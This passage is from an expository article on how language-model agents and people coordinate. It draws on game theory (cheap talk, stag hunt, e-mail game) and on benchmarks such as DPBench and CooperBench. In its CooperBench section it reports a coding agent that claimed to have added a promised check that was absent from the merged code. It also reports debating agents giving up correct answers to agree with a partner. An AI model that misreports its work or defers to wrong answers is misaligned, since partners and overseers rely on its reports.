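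| GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model | 1.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Fixed rule with a 30% chance of updating | 75.0 | 80.0 | 83.2 |
| Random colours | 68.8 | 54.4 | 50.0 |

The o3 agents escaped the loop, but in the two smaller rings they scored only a few points more than random choice, and the fixed rule outscored them in every case. Their strength was keeping a good arrangement once they found it. They almost never made a move that added clashes, whereas the fixed rule did so in roughly 7 to 11% of steps. A low rate of such moves means little on its own, because GPT-4.1 nano matched o3's rate in the smallest ring by remaining stuck.

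In their notes, the o3 agents often recommended waiting a turn before switching. Waiting would not help if they all waited and then switched at the same time. In one ring of five, waiting worked because three agents held their colours while the other two kept changing. The agents were not identical, since each had a different number, and the models' outputs also included some randomness.

Parsaee and colleagues also gave o3's notes to o3-mini, a smaller model that had always failed on the ring of three. With the notes, o3-mini escaped the loop in two of three trials. In a few other trials on that ring, GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reduced the clashes to one. One GPT-5.1 agent proposed that the agent with the smallest number should switch while the others stayed, which replaces chance with a fixed role. These models are about a year old, and the trials were too few to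 measure how reliable they are.

### Changing too much, too often

Agents can also overcorrect when they adjust a number. In Group Binary Search, players each submit a number, trying to make the total match a hidden target. They cannot talk or see each other's guesses. After each round, they all learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much.

Suppose two players learn that their total is 20 below the target. If each adds 20, the total becomes 20 above, and if each then subtracts 20, it returns to 20 below. With three players, the error doubles every round if each player corrects all of it. The group hits the target if each player corrects an equal share of the error, or if one player corrects all of it and the others change nothing.

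*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares language models with people who had played the same game in an earlier study. Groups had 2 to 17 players and played up to 15 rounds per game. The table gives the average number of rounds groups took to solve the game, counting unsolved games as 15. The two models reasoned step by step before answering.

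| Group and feedback | People | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 players, size of error | 4.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| 2–3 players, direction only | 9.3 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 4–7 players, size of error | 8.7 | 8.4 | 14.6 |
| 4–7 players, direction only | 10.8 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| 10–17 players, size of error | 11.1 | 12.0 | 14.8 |
| 10–17 players, direction only | 12.9 | 12.6 | 14.1 |

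The stronger model was about as fast as people overall. But Llama 3.3 did worse when it was given the size of the error. Averaged across the conditions, human groups corrected about 77% of the error in a round, while model groups corrected about 139% and so overshot.

Models also changed their guesses far more often than people did. Human groups changed theirs less as they approached the target. In the largest groups, 19% of human players kept the same number throughout a game, which helped the others by leaving them fewer changes to account for. No model ever did this. Copies of one model sometimes submitted identical guesses, but mixing different models did not help, and neither did advising them to develop consistent roles.

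Maini and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, by rewarding it for keeping its guess and giving a coherent reason. Its chance of staying rose from near 0% to near 100%. Groups with intermediate chances of staying often solved the most games in the fewest rounds, much as a moderate *q* works best for Ana and Ben.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) ran a version of the game in which GPT-4.1 agents learned only the direction of the error. Across 7,150 groups, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes outputs more random, increased the odds by about 50%, enough to raise a 50% success rate to 60%. But Maini and colleagues found that temperature made little difference to their models, so a designer should not count on it. When Riedl gave the agents different personas and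 also told them to think about what the others might do, they took on complementary roles.

### Too many agents at the bar

When agents share a limited resource, some of them need to hold back. In the El Farol Bar problem, each agent decides whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if it is not overcrowded. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses this problem to model agents drawing on a shared supply of power or computing. Its 43 experiments each ran for 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents. An agent gained 1 point for going when there was room or staying away when the bar was overcrowded, and lost 1 point otherwise.

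With four agents and room for two, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overcrowded the bar in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models did so in 53.8%. If each agent decided by tossing a coin, they would overcrowd it in only 31.25% of rounds, the chance of three or four heads. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models reason alike and so make the same choice, but they note that the runs also differed in other ways, such as the personalities they assigned to the agents.

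The overcrowding rate alone does not show that the agents moved together. Four agents who each independently went 75% of the time would overcrowd the bar in 74% of rounds. The scoring also encouraged them to go. If the other three decide by coin toss, an agent wins half the time by going and only one time in eight by staying away. Self-interested agents who all used the same odds would settle on going about 65% of the time, and would overcrowd the bar in 57% of rounds. The larger models exceeded that rate, but the smaller models came close to it, so their result may reflect the incentives as much as any failure to coordinate.

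When three agents competed for one place, their personality prompts strongly affected how often they overcrowded the bar. Three optimists overcrowded it in 89% of rounds and three cautious agents in 25%, about the same as agents who each went a third of the time at random. But caution also has a drawback, because across all the experiments some of the agents who rarely went never got in during 100 rounds. If they were controlling equipment that needed power, that would amount to a breakdown.

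### When chance is a poor remedy

When identical agents have only two options, random switching needs a second try because they still fail to differ at least half the time in a single round, but with many options one draw may be enough. Most of the agents that picked the same branch name in Anthropic's trial could have avoided the clash by adding a random number. With six random digits, the chance of any clash among 30 agents is about 1 in 2,300.

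A collision may also do too much damage for trial and error. Suppose two cars wait at a junction, and in each round each goes with probability *p*. The first time anyone moves, both move with probability *p*/(2 − *p*). If *p* is 50%, they crash one time in three. Lowering *p* to 1% cuts the risk to about 0.5%, but then it takes about 50 rounds on average for anyone to move. Where crashes are serious, a fixed right of way is better than either value of *p*.

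Agents may also fail to randomise. Kuusisto and Rönnholm warn that two computers using the same pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random but follows from its starting value, could switch in the same rounds for ever. With language models, a high temperature can vary the wording without changing the decision. Mori and Johnson found that flipping the final decision 15% of the time kept choices more varied than temperature alone. But flipping does not correct a bias. If all four agents want to go to the bar, each still goes 85% of the time, and they overcrowd it in 89% of rounds. A designer can avoid both problems by setting the probability directly and having ordinary code make a separate draw for each agent.

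Separate draws are right for deciding who switches, but a shared draw is better for deciding where to meet. If Ana and Ben see the same coin and heads means "switch", they both switch or both stay, so they clash again. They would match at the first attempt if heads meant "plan A" instead. *Buridan’s ass in coordination games* uses shared randomness to pick the action, which makes players likely to choose the same one even though each acts on a separate observation.

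## Talking before acting

Agents who can talk before they act don't have to rely on chance to coordinate. If Ana tells Ben, "I'm going for A," and he believes her, both do best by picking A, even though her statement doesn't bind her.

But Ben may not believe her. If he ignores everything she says, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if her words carry no information, he is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, points out that adding a round of talk to a coordination game therefore does not make coordination the only possible prediction. Theorists have to add an assumption about when players take words at face value.

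### Announcing at the same time

In Farrell's 1987 model, both players simultaneously announce what they intend to do. If the announcements are compatible, the players act on them. If not, the players announce again. If the rounds end without compatible announcements, they play the equilibrium they would have played without talking.

Suppose Ana and Ben each name plan A or plan B with probability 1/2 in each round. A round fails if they name different plans, which happens half the time, so *T* rounds all fail with probability (1/2)^*T*. That is one in eight after three rounds and less than one in a thousand after ten.

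If each agent cares about the other's payoff as much as their own, both want only to match, and even odds of naming either favourite are the only stable choice. If each were more likely to name their own favourite, either could match more often by naming the other's, and the reverse holds if each were more likely to give way.

If they are self-interested, each would rather the other gave way, and this slows them down. Let *q* be the chance that Ben names his own favourite, and *v* what each of them can expect if the round fails:

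- If Ana names A, she expects 3(1 − *q*) + *vq*.
- If Ana names B, she expects *v*(1 − *q*) + 2*q*.

These are equal when *q* = (3 − *v*)/(5 − 2*v*). In the last round, failure leaves each of them with the 1.5 they would get without talking, so they insist 75% of the time and expect 1.875. With two rounds left, failure is worth 1.875, so they insist 90% of the time, and with three left they insist 99% of the time.

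| Rounds of talk | Full concern: settled by talk | Full concern: expected total | Self-interest: settled by talk | Self-interest: expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.13 | 0% | 3.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 4.06 | 38% | 3.75 |
| 2 | 75% | 4.53 | 49% | 3.98 |
| 3 | 88% | 4.77 | 50% | 4.00 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 5.00 | 50% | 4.00 |

A self-interested pair gains a good deal from one round of talk and almost nothing after the second, because extra rounds mostly give them more time to hold out. Their combined payoff never rises above 4. Once waiting is worth 2 to each of them, neither has any reason to give way, since giving way also yields 2. Farrell found more generally that cheap talk cannot coordinate players completely if their interests conflict even slightly.

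Goodwill therefore matters much more once agents can talk. Full concern for each other gained Ana and Ben only an eighth of a point when they could not talk, but it gains them about three quarters of a point with three rounds of talk, because they stop using the conversation to hold out.

### Which messages deserve belief

A message about what the speaker will do is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it is true. According to Lo, Farrell held that players should believe a self-committing message, but the game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that they should believe it only if it is also self-signalling.

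Ana's "I'm going for A" has both properties. She would go for A if Ben believed her. If she were secretly going for B, she would not want him to believe her, because he would pick A and she would get 0 instead of 2.

Aumann's objection applies to games like the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, and either can settle for a hare. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (2010), use these payoffs:

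| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **One hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **One hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The hunters do best when both hunt stag, and this is an equilibrium, but hunting stag is risky. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p* expects 9*p* from hunting stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from hunting hare, so stag is worth the risk only if *p* is above 7/8.

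"I'll hunt stag" is self-committing, because if the partner believes it and hunts stag too, the speaker gets 9 by hunting stag and 8 by hunting hare. But a speaker who has already decided to hunt hare would say it too, because a hare hunter gets 8 if the partner hunts stag and only 7 if the partner hunts hare. Since sincere and insincere speakers would send the same message, Aumann concluded that the partner learns nothing from it.

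Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, recognised that Aumann's argument was strong but still suspected that talk would help the hunters a good deal in coordinating on the stag. One defence of their view is that Aumann's argument is strongest when the speaker chooses first and speaks afterwards. Someone who speaks before choosing, and persuades the partner to hunt stag, then has every reason to hunt it too. The economist Charness found that people coordinated better when they sent their messages before choosing than when they chose first.

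Aumann's objection can also fail when agents care about each other's payoffs. Suppose a hare hunter gives the partner's payoff a weight of *a*. The outcome is worth 8 to the hare hunter if the partner chases the stag alone, and 7 + 7*a* if the partner hunts hare too. When *a* is above 1/7, the hare hunter would rather the partner knew the truth. So, at least with these payoffs, "I'll hunt stag" is self-signalling between agents who wish each other even moderately well.

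### One speaker or two

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, compared silence with one-way talk, where only one player could announce a choice, and two-way talk, where both announced at once. The same group (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, made this comparison in other games, including a stag hunt. Ellingsen and Östling give the average rates. For the stag hunt, the table counts only pairs in which both players took the risk.

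| | No talk | One-way talk | Two-way talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 48% | 95% | 55% |
| Stag hunt | 0% | 53% | 91% |

In the battle of the sexes, players have trouble coordinating because they are in identical positions. Letting only one player speak removes this difficulty, because one announces a choice and the other follows. If both speak, their positions are identical again, and each can announce their own favourite. Three rounds of two-way talk did better than one, consistent with Farrell's model, but one-way talk still did best. Under two-way talk, 27% of players chose to stay silent, so some of those pairs had only one speaker or none.

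Stag hunters have no trouble deciding who should do what, since both should hunt the stag, but each lacks confidence that the other will take the risk. One-way talk reassures only the listener, because the speaker has promised to take the risk and heard nothing back. When both speak, each hears the other make that promise.

Later experiments weaken the case for two-way talk in stag hunts. Ellingsen and Östling report that in an experiment by Burton, Loomes and Sefton with somewhat different payoffs, 52% of pairs reached the better outcome with one-way talk but only 34% with two-way talk. In a game that Clark, Kay and Sefton based on the 1992 stag hunt, 70% of pairs reached it with two-way talk, compared with 2% without talk. In a more standard stag hunt, only 19% of pairs reached it with two-way talk.

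A difference in payoffs may explain the last result. In the 1992 game, the safe option pays the same whatever the partner does, so a player who takes it gains nothing by luring the partner into the risky one. In a standard stag hunt that player does gain, so by Aumann's argument messages should lose their effect. But in other stag hunts with one-way talk, pairs reached the better outcome 84% of the time in one study and 86% in another. Talk usually helps in a stag hunt, but how many players should talk is less certain and depends on whether a speaker could profit from a false promise.

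Larger groups need more communication to coordinate. In a weak-link game, each player chooses how much effort to put in and the lowest effort determines everyone's result, so one member who doubts the others can lower the result for the whole group. Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber reviewed the experiments and concluded that talk can bring large groups to the best outcome, but only if every member sends a message and everyone knows what the others sent.

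### What listeners make of the messages

Ellingsen and Östling explain these patterns with level-k reasoning, in which each player expects the partner to think one step less. Their level-0 player picks an action at random and announces it honestly, so a level-1 player believes whatever the partner announces. Ellingsen and Östling also assume that players tell the truth when they would gain nothing by lying.

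When only Ana speaks, she and Ben always match on her favourite, A. If she is a level-1 speaker, she expects an average of 2 from insisting and 1 from deferring, so she announces A and picks it. At higher levels she also announces and picks A, because she expects Ben to follow her. Ben believes her and picks A.

If both speak at once, the model predicts different failures at different levels:

- **Two level-1 players** each name a plan at random and then follow the other's message. If Ana names A and Ben names B, she switches to B and he switches to A. They match only when they happen to name the same plan, which is half the time.
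- **Two level-2 players** each expect the other to follow, so both announce their own favourite and both insist.
- **Two level-3 players** each expect the other to insist. Both announce that they will give way, and both then do so, even though each has heard the other's offer.

The level-3 players both give way, even though each has heard the other offer to do so. Each assumes the other's offer is a random message from a level-1 player, who will follow whatever announcement they heard. An offer to give way therefore helps only if the listener is prepared to accept it.

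Without messages, level-1 players in the stag hunt choose hare, which averages 7.5 against a random partner, compared with 4.5 for stag. Players at higher levels also choose hare. When players can talk, two players at level 2 or above always hunt the stag. Two-way talk gives a higher average payoff than one-way talk as long as fewer than two thirds of players are at level 1.

The model depends heavily on its assumption that players have some preference for truth, without which messages have no effect. Ellingsen and Östling also admit that most existing experiments test the model poorly, because it describes people's first attempt at a game and experimenters usually have people play many rounds. *Let's talk it over* applies level-k reasoning to Farrell's longer conversations and partly supports his assumptions about how players use language.

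Talk can also make coordination worse. In one of Ellingsen and Östling's examples, the first player chooses W or X and the second chooses Y or Z.

| | Second picks Y | Second picks Z |
|---|---|---|
| **First picks W** | 3, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **First picks X** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

W is always better for the first player, and without talk, players at level 1 and above reach W and Y. With talk, a level-2 first player announces X but plays W, hoping the second player will believe the message and pick Z. The outcome W and Z gives the first player 4 and the second nothing. Before adding a message channel, a designer should look for outcomes where an agent gains by announcing one action, being believed, and taking another.

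### Language models with one message each

In the battle of the sexes, messages helped people least when both players could send one before acting, and they seem to help language models little in that arrangement too. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of agents in a version of the game that paid 10 and 7 for a match. Over ten rounds without messages, GPT-4o agents went from almost never matching to matching a moderate share of the time. When each agent sent a message before every round, they improved only slightly and matched less overall. Llama 4 Maverick agents also did slightly worse with messages. The results varied with the language of the game and had wide margins of error.

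Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested communication between agents in *DPBench*, using the dining philosophers problem, in which each agent needs two forks to eat. At each step, all five agents chose simultaneously whether to grab the left fork, grab the right fork, put down what they held, or wait. A trial lasted up to 30 steps and counted as a deadlock if every fork was in use and no agent had two, or if time ran out before every agent had eaten enough.

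Without messages, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of trials, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in only 13%. Copies of a model often all reach for the same side, which random agents rarely do.

The researchers then varied the arrangements for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone.

| Arrangement | Trials | Deadlock | Meals per step |
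|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 30 | 90.0% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds | 20 | 0.0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds | 20 | 5.0% | 0.53 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours | 20 | 5.0% | 0.59 |
| Prompt to wait sometimes before grabbing | 20 | 0.0% | 0.28 |
| Prompt with an ordering rule | 20 | 0.0% | 0.73 |

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that one round of conversation is too few for the agents to settle on different roles, but three are enough. The effect of the longer conversations is too large to be luck, though zero deadlocks in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. Llama 4 Maverick, the other model with 30 trials, also gained nothing from a single round. It deadlocked in 93% of the trials with one round.

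The single-message and longer conversations may have differed in more than the number of rounds. Hasan and BusiReddyGari describe the single message as coming before the action, but their published prompt asks for both in the same reply. If the agents did answer that way, they made their first grab before reading any messages. The longer conversations used a separate prompt, which asked each agent what it intended to do and what it wanted its neighbours to do. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reading the others' messages before acting, or from being asked a better question.

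The ordering rule served the same purpose without any talk. Under it, even-numbered philosophers took the right fork first and odd-numbered ones took the left. It produced the most meals and needed no extra model calls, whereas three rounds of messages needed four to five times as many calls. But it shared the meals less evenly, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfectly equal, compared with 0.69 for three rounds of talk. When a designer knows the conflict in advance, a rule resolves it with fewer model calls, but talk is more useful for conflicts that nobody foresaw.

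### Grabbing too soon and waiting too long

DPBench counts two opposite faults as deadlock. In one, all the agents grab a fork at once, so each ends up with only one. Acting one at a time should prevent this, and four of the six kinds of agent, including the random one, never deadlocked when they took turns.

Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of those trials and Grok 4.1 in 25%, but their logs show a different problem. Claude spent about 36% of its actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini, and most of its other actions in failed trials were grabs that achieved nothing. No agent held two forks or put one down before time ran out.

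These faults need opposite advice. Telling Gemini to wait sometimes ended its deadlocks, but the same advice could only worsen the problem in a model that already waits too much. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest explicitly telling such a model not to wait, though they did not test this. A designer cannot tell from the deadlock rate alone which advice to give, so it helps to count how often the agents grab, release and wait.

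### Late messages and broken promises

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks. In each task, the two agents added different features to the same program. The features were compatible, but their code usually overlapped. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the agents' changes and ran tests for both features.

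GPT-5 completed 315 of the tasks when one agent built both features and 183 when two agents shared the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 with one agent and 168 with two. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may lose less by working in pairs.

Messages barely affected these results. Pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded 27.9% of the time with or without them. Most of the models produced fewer merge conflicts when they could talk, because they could agree who would edit which lines. But two agents can avoid editing the same lines and still write code that doesn't work together. One pair divided the lines carefully but never discussed what values their shared settings should have.

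Part of the problem was timing, as some messages arrived too late to affect the partner's decisions. Agents also left some direct questions unanswered. Pairs had merge conflicts 29% of the time when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, and 52% of the time otherwise. Agents that plan early may also be better organised in other ways, but the difference held at almost every level of difficulty. Pairs that avoided conflicts also named more files and line numbers.

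Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures and attributed 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions. In 42%, one agent had explained its work clearly and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In the remaining 32%, an agent broke a promise. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code did not contain it. Its partner had relied on the report and could not see the first agent's copy of the code.

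This differs from the deception in Ellingsen and Östling's example, because the coding agents had nothing to gain by breaking their word. Their promises were both self-committing and self-signalling, in game theory's terms, yet the agents still failed to keep them. *When Plans Collide* describes a similar failure in negotiations over shared resources. A single agent could find the best plan for both sides, but pairs revealed too little, fixed on early proposals made without the relevant facts, and sometimes dropped an agreed plan when it was time to act. The theory of cheap talk covers whether an agent will want to keep its word but not whether it will remember to, so a designer has to test for that.

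### Agreeing too readily

Ana and Ben need only to match, so it helps if one of them, but not both, gives way as soon as the other disagrees. In a debate about a question of fact, however, agreement is worth little if the answer is wrong.

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) had copies of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B answer questions, read each other's answers and revise their own. They counted how often the group failed to end up unanimously correct in debates where the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right. On a test of common sense, pairs without a judge failed in 80 to 86% of these cases. The pairs answered 81 to 84% of all questions correctly, compared with about 85% for a single agent.

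The failures include debates that ended with the agents still divided, so excessive agreement did not cause all of them. But in one example, a debater gave up the right answer to match its partner's mistaken reasoning, and Yao and colleagues found that agents more inclined to echo others failed more often. Groups of three failed less often on the same test, in 43 to 52% of cases.

Yao and colleagues also used prompts to make agents more or less agreeable, on a scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Debates without a judge went worst when every agent was a peacemaker and best when the group had some of each. The troublemakers kept raising objections, and the peacemakers could still accept a better answer. This resembles the earlier result that a group of agents coordinates best when some keep their choices fixed while others adjust.

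It may be better for agents not to debate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debating teams, each made up of ten copies of a small model, with agents that rechecked their own answers. The debaters adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. They were no more accurate than the agents working alone, and used two to three times as much text.

### Arranging the conversation

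When two agents prefer different outcomes, one should propose an outcome and the other should follow the proposal. As Charness notes, the outcome then depends on who has the right to speak. Rotating that right or drawing lots for it is therefore fairer. When the agents all want the same risky outcome, each should say that it will take part and wait to hear from everyone else before acting.

Unlike a fixed rule, talk can take account of changing circumstances. On the day when plan B is worth 9 to Ben, he can tell Ana, and they can choose B for a total of 11. Ben has no reason to exaggerate if he cares about Ana's payoff as much as his own, but if he is self-interested, he might claim that B is worth 9 to him every day. Agents with full concern for each other can both report what they have at stake, but only one of them should announce the plan, even when the reports seem to make the right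 choice obvious, because the reports may leave a tie.

If one agent proposes and the other reliably follows, one message is enough. If both must announce at the same time, and each chooses its announcement at random with even odds, seven rounds bring the risk of failure below 1%. Self-interested agents gain almost nothing after two rounds, so they do better to appoint a speaker than to keep talking. In either case, the agents should hear each other before they start work, and they need a default plan in case the rounds run out without agreement.

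Agents need a rule for when a plan is settled. One such rule is that the first plan both of them name in the same round is final. Without a rule, a considerate agent can undo an agreement. Suppose Ana and Ben have settled on A, and Ana adds, "B would be fine too." Ben may switch to B to please her while she stays with A. They could prevent this by agreeing that the plan changes only if one of them proposes a new one and the other explicitly accepts it.

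The agreement should also be specific enough to check, such as a list of files, line ranges and agreed values rather than "I'll handle the settings", which leaves a partner guessing. In CooperBench, when agents divided their work successfully, both confirmed the division, whereas others only announced their plans. When a partner cannot see the promised work, Khatua and colleagues recommend sending evidence, such as the relevant piece of code, and checking that the parts fit together before anyone declares the job finished.

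## Acting when messages may be lost

Even honest, well-timed talk can fail if the channel sometimes loses messages, because the sender may not know when one is lost. If Ana writes "I'll go with your plan" and hears nothing, she doesn't know whether Ben received it. He could confirm, but then he wouldn't know whether his confirmation arrived.

### The coordinated attack problem

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two generals camped on hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. The computer scientist Jim Gray formalised the problem in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum,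 2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

Suppose General A sends General B a message proposing that they attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. B knows that A won't attack without the acknowledgement, so B needs to know that it arrived, and A has to acknowledge it in turn.

No number of acknowledgements is enough. Halpern and Moses prove this by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack:

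1. Zero messages are not enough, because B would not know about the plan.
2. Suppose that *k* messages are not enough, but that some plan lets the generals attack safely after *k* + 1.
3. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if it had been lost.
4. A safe plan never lets one general attack alone, so the other must attack even without the last message.
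5. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and *k* messages were enough after all, which contradicts step 2.

If the generals insist on certainty, they can therefore never attack, even on a night when every message gets through. But the proof doesn't rule out a plan with a good chance of success.

### Why the generals need common knowledge

Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge. After the first, B knows the plan; after the second, A knows that B knows; after the third, B knows that A knows that B knows. Common knowledge requires every level, and Halpern and Moses prove that generals who are certain to attack together must have common knowledge of the attack.

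Some tasks need only a few levels. In another of their examples, two children each have mud on their forehead and can see the other's mud but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which both already know, and then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Each then realises that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and said yes, so both say yes the second time. The announcement helped because it let each child know that the other knew at least one of them was muddy, which telling each child in secret would not have done.

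### The electronic mail game

The generals insist on certainty, but most agents would accept a small risk. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that a small risk of losing messages can still prevent joint action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the players are Lizzi and Joanna, and each day has a 51% chance of being ordinary and a 49% chance of being special. Each player must either wait or go. The payoffs below are a numerical example of the version in Dulleck's *The E-Mail Game Revisited* (2002).

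| | Ordinary day | Special day |
|---|---|---|
| **Both wait** | 2 each | 0 each |
| **Both go** | 0 each | 2 each |
| **Only one goes** | −3 for the one who goes, 1 for the other | −3 for the one who goes, 1 for the other |

Only Lizzi learns which kind of day it is. On a special day, her computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's. Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each player sees how many messages her own computer sent, and then chooses. If each message has a 10% chance of being lost, the computers send ten on average before they stop.

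On an ordinary day, Lizzi waits, because waiting is better whatever Joanna does. If Joanna receives nothing, the chance that it is an ordinary day is 0.51/(0.51 + 0.49 × 0.1), or about 91%, so she waits too.

Now suppose that Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply. There are two possible reasons:

- The original message was lost, which happens 10% of the time.
- The message arrived but the reply was lost, which happens 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time.

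If Lizzi gets no reply, the chance that her original message was lost is 10/19, or about 53%. This is more likely than a lost reply because a reply can be lost only if the original got through. If the original was lost, Joanna is waiting. Even if Joanna would go after receiving the message, Lizzi's expected payoff from going is (10/19)(−3) + (9/19)(2), or about −0.63. Her payoff from waiting is at least 0, so she waits.

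Suppose that Joanna received the first message and confirmed it, but heard nothing more. By the same calculation, there is a 53% chance that her confirmation was lost. If it was, Lizzi is waiting for the reason just given, so Joanna waits too. The same argument applies at every later step, so the only equilibrium is for both always to wait, even after a hundred messages. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

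### When confirmations do harm

The game changes if the computers send no confirmations. On a special day, Lizzi sends one message and knows it has a 90% chance of arriving. If Joanna goes whenever she receives it, Lizzi expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 from going and 0.9 from waiting, so she goes. Joanna then does best to go if the message reaches her and wait if it doesn't. Joint action is now an equilibrium, but so is both always waiting.

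The confirmations did harm because they made hearing nothing a sign that the message might be lost. Lizzi would otherwise always be 90% sure that her message arrived, but when she expects a confirmation and hears nothing, her confidence falls to 47%.

Requiring more confirmations before acting doesn't remove the risk either. Suppose Lizzi will go once she has received a set number of confirmations, and Joanna will go once she has received Lizzi's reply to the last one. If that reply is lost, Lizzi goes alone.

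| Confirmations Lizzi needs | Both go | Lizzi goes alone | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 73% | 8% | 19% |
| 4 | 39% | 4% | 57% |

Lizzi goes alone less often only because she goes less often. Whenever she goes, there is still a 10% chance that Joanna doesn't. In *Three is a crowd*, De Jaegher and Rosenkranz (2009) describe how players can lock each other into demanding many confirmations before they act.

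Players can also act together if they care enough about each other. In Rubinstein's argument, the payoffs are everything the players care about. A self-interested Lizzi who hears nothing back waits to protect herself, which leaves Joanna to go alone if the message did arrive. Suppose Lizzi expects Joanna to go whenever the message arrives, and gives Joanna's payoff a weight of *a*. Her expected value is (28*a* − 12)/19 from going and (9 − 27*a*)/19 from waiting, so she goes if *a* is above 21/55, or about 0.38. Players who care about each other this much can keep a plan to act on the first message, even if they also send confirmations. They still have to expect each other to follow that plan, because both always waiting remains an equilibrium.

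### Would real people hold back?

It seems absurd that two people who had exchanged a hundred confirmations would still wait. Dulleck suggests that people don't carry out every step of the induction, and shows that joint action can then be an equilibrium. Suppose both players count messages exactly up to four and think of anything more as "many". If Lizzi's computer has sent many messages, she no longer asks whether her last one arrived, only whether Joanna's computer has also sent many. It has unless Lizzi's fifth message was lost, so Lizzi is at least 90% sure that it has, and both can go.

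Laboratory evidence gives this objection less support than one might expect. *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission* (Kawagoe and Takizawa, 2012) tested several versions of the game to check a theory by Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson, which predicts that players will heed the messages if they choose whether to send them or if communicating has a cost. The study found little evidence for this prediction, and some results contradicted it.

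Other experiments suggest that people can coordinate without common knowledge. *You Better Play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2012) reports an experiment in which pairs played a weak-link game for 13 rounds, with new partners each round. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7. If both chose 7, each earned 13, and if both chose 1, each earned 7. A player who chose 7 when their partner chose 1 earned only 1. After a few practice rounds, players in one group saw advice on their screens to choose 7. Players in a second group also sent the advice to their partner and received a notice that the partner had read it. In a third group, the experimenter read the advice aloud to everyone.

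All three kinds of advice helped, and players coordinated more often with the read notices than with the public announcement. But the players with read notices saw the advice in every round, while the others heard it once, so repetition may explain the difference. The experiment also did not test what people do when a notice fails to arrive.

People also take shortcuts in judging what others know. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants watched videos of two people learning of the same event. When the two saw it in full view of each other, 89.5% of participants accepted that the pair could have beliefs about each other's beliefs 18 levels deep. When each saw it from hiding, 17.5% still accepted this, although neither person knew that the other had seen anything. The paper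 also summarises earlier experiments in which people imagining a stag hunt were more willing to cooperate after a public smoke signal than after a series of one-way messages. These shortcuts let people act without endless confirmations, but someone who wrongly assumes that a message is common knowledge may act alone.

### Weaker kinds of shared knowledge

Halpern and Moses prove that when messages may be lost, nothing becomes common knowledge that would not have become so without any messages. Even guaranteed delivery may not be enough to create common knowledge. Suppose a message from one robot to another arrives either at once or a second later, and neither robot can tell which. The sender has to wait one second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver doesn't know when that second began, so the sender must wait another second to be sure that the receiver knows the sender is sure.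 Each further level of knowledge takes another second, so the message's arrival never becomes common knowledge.

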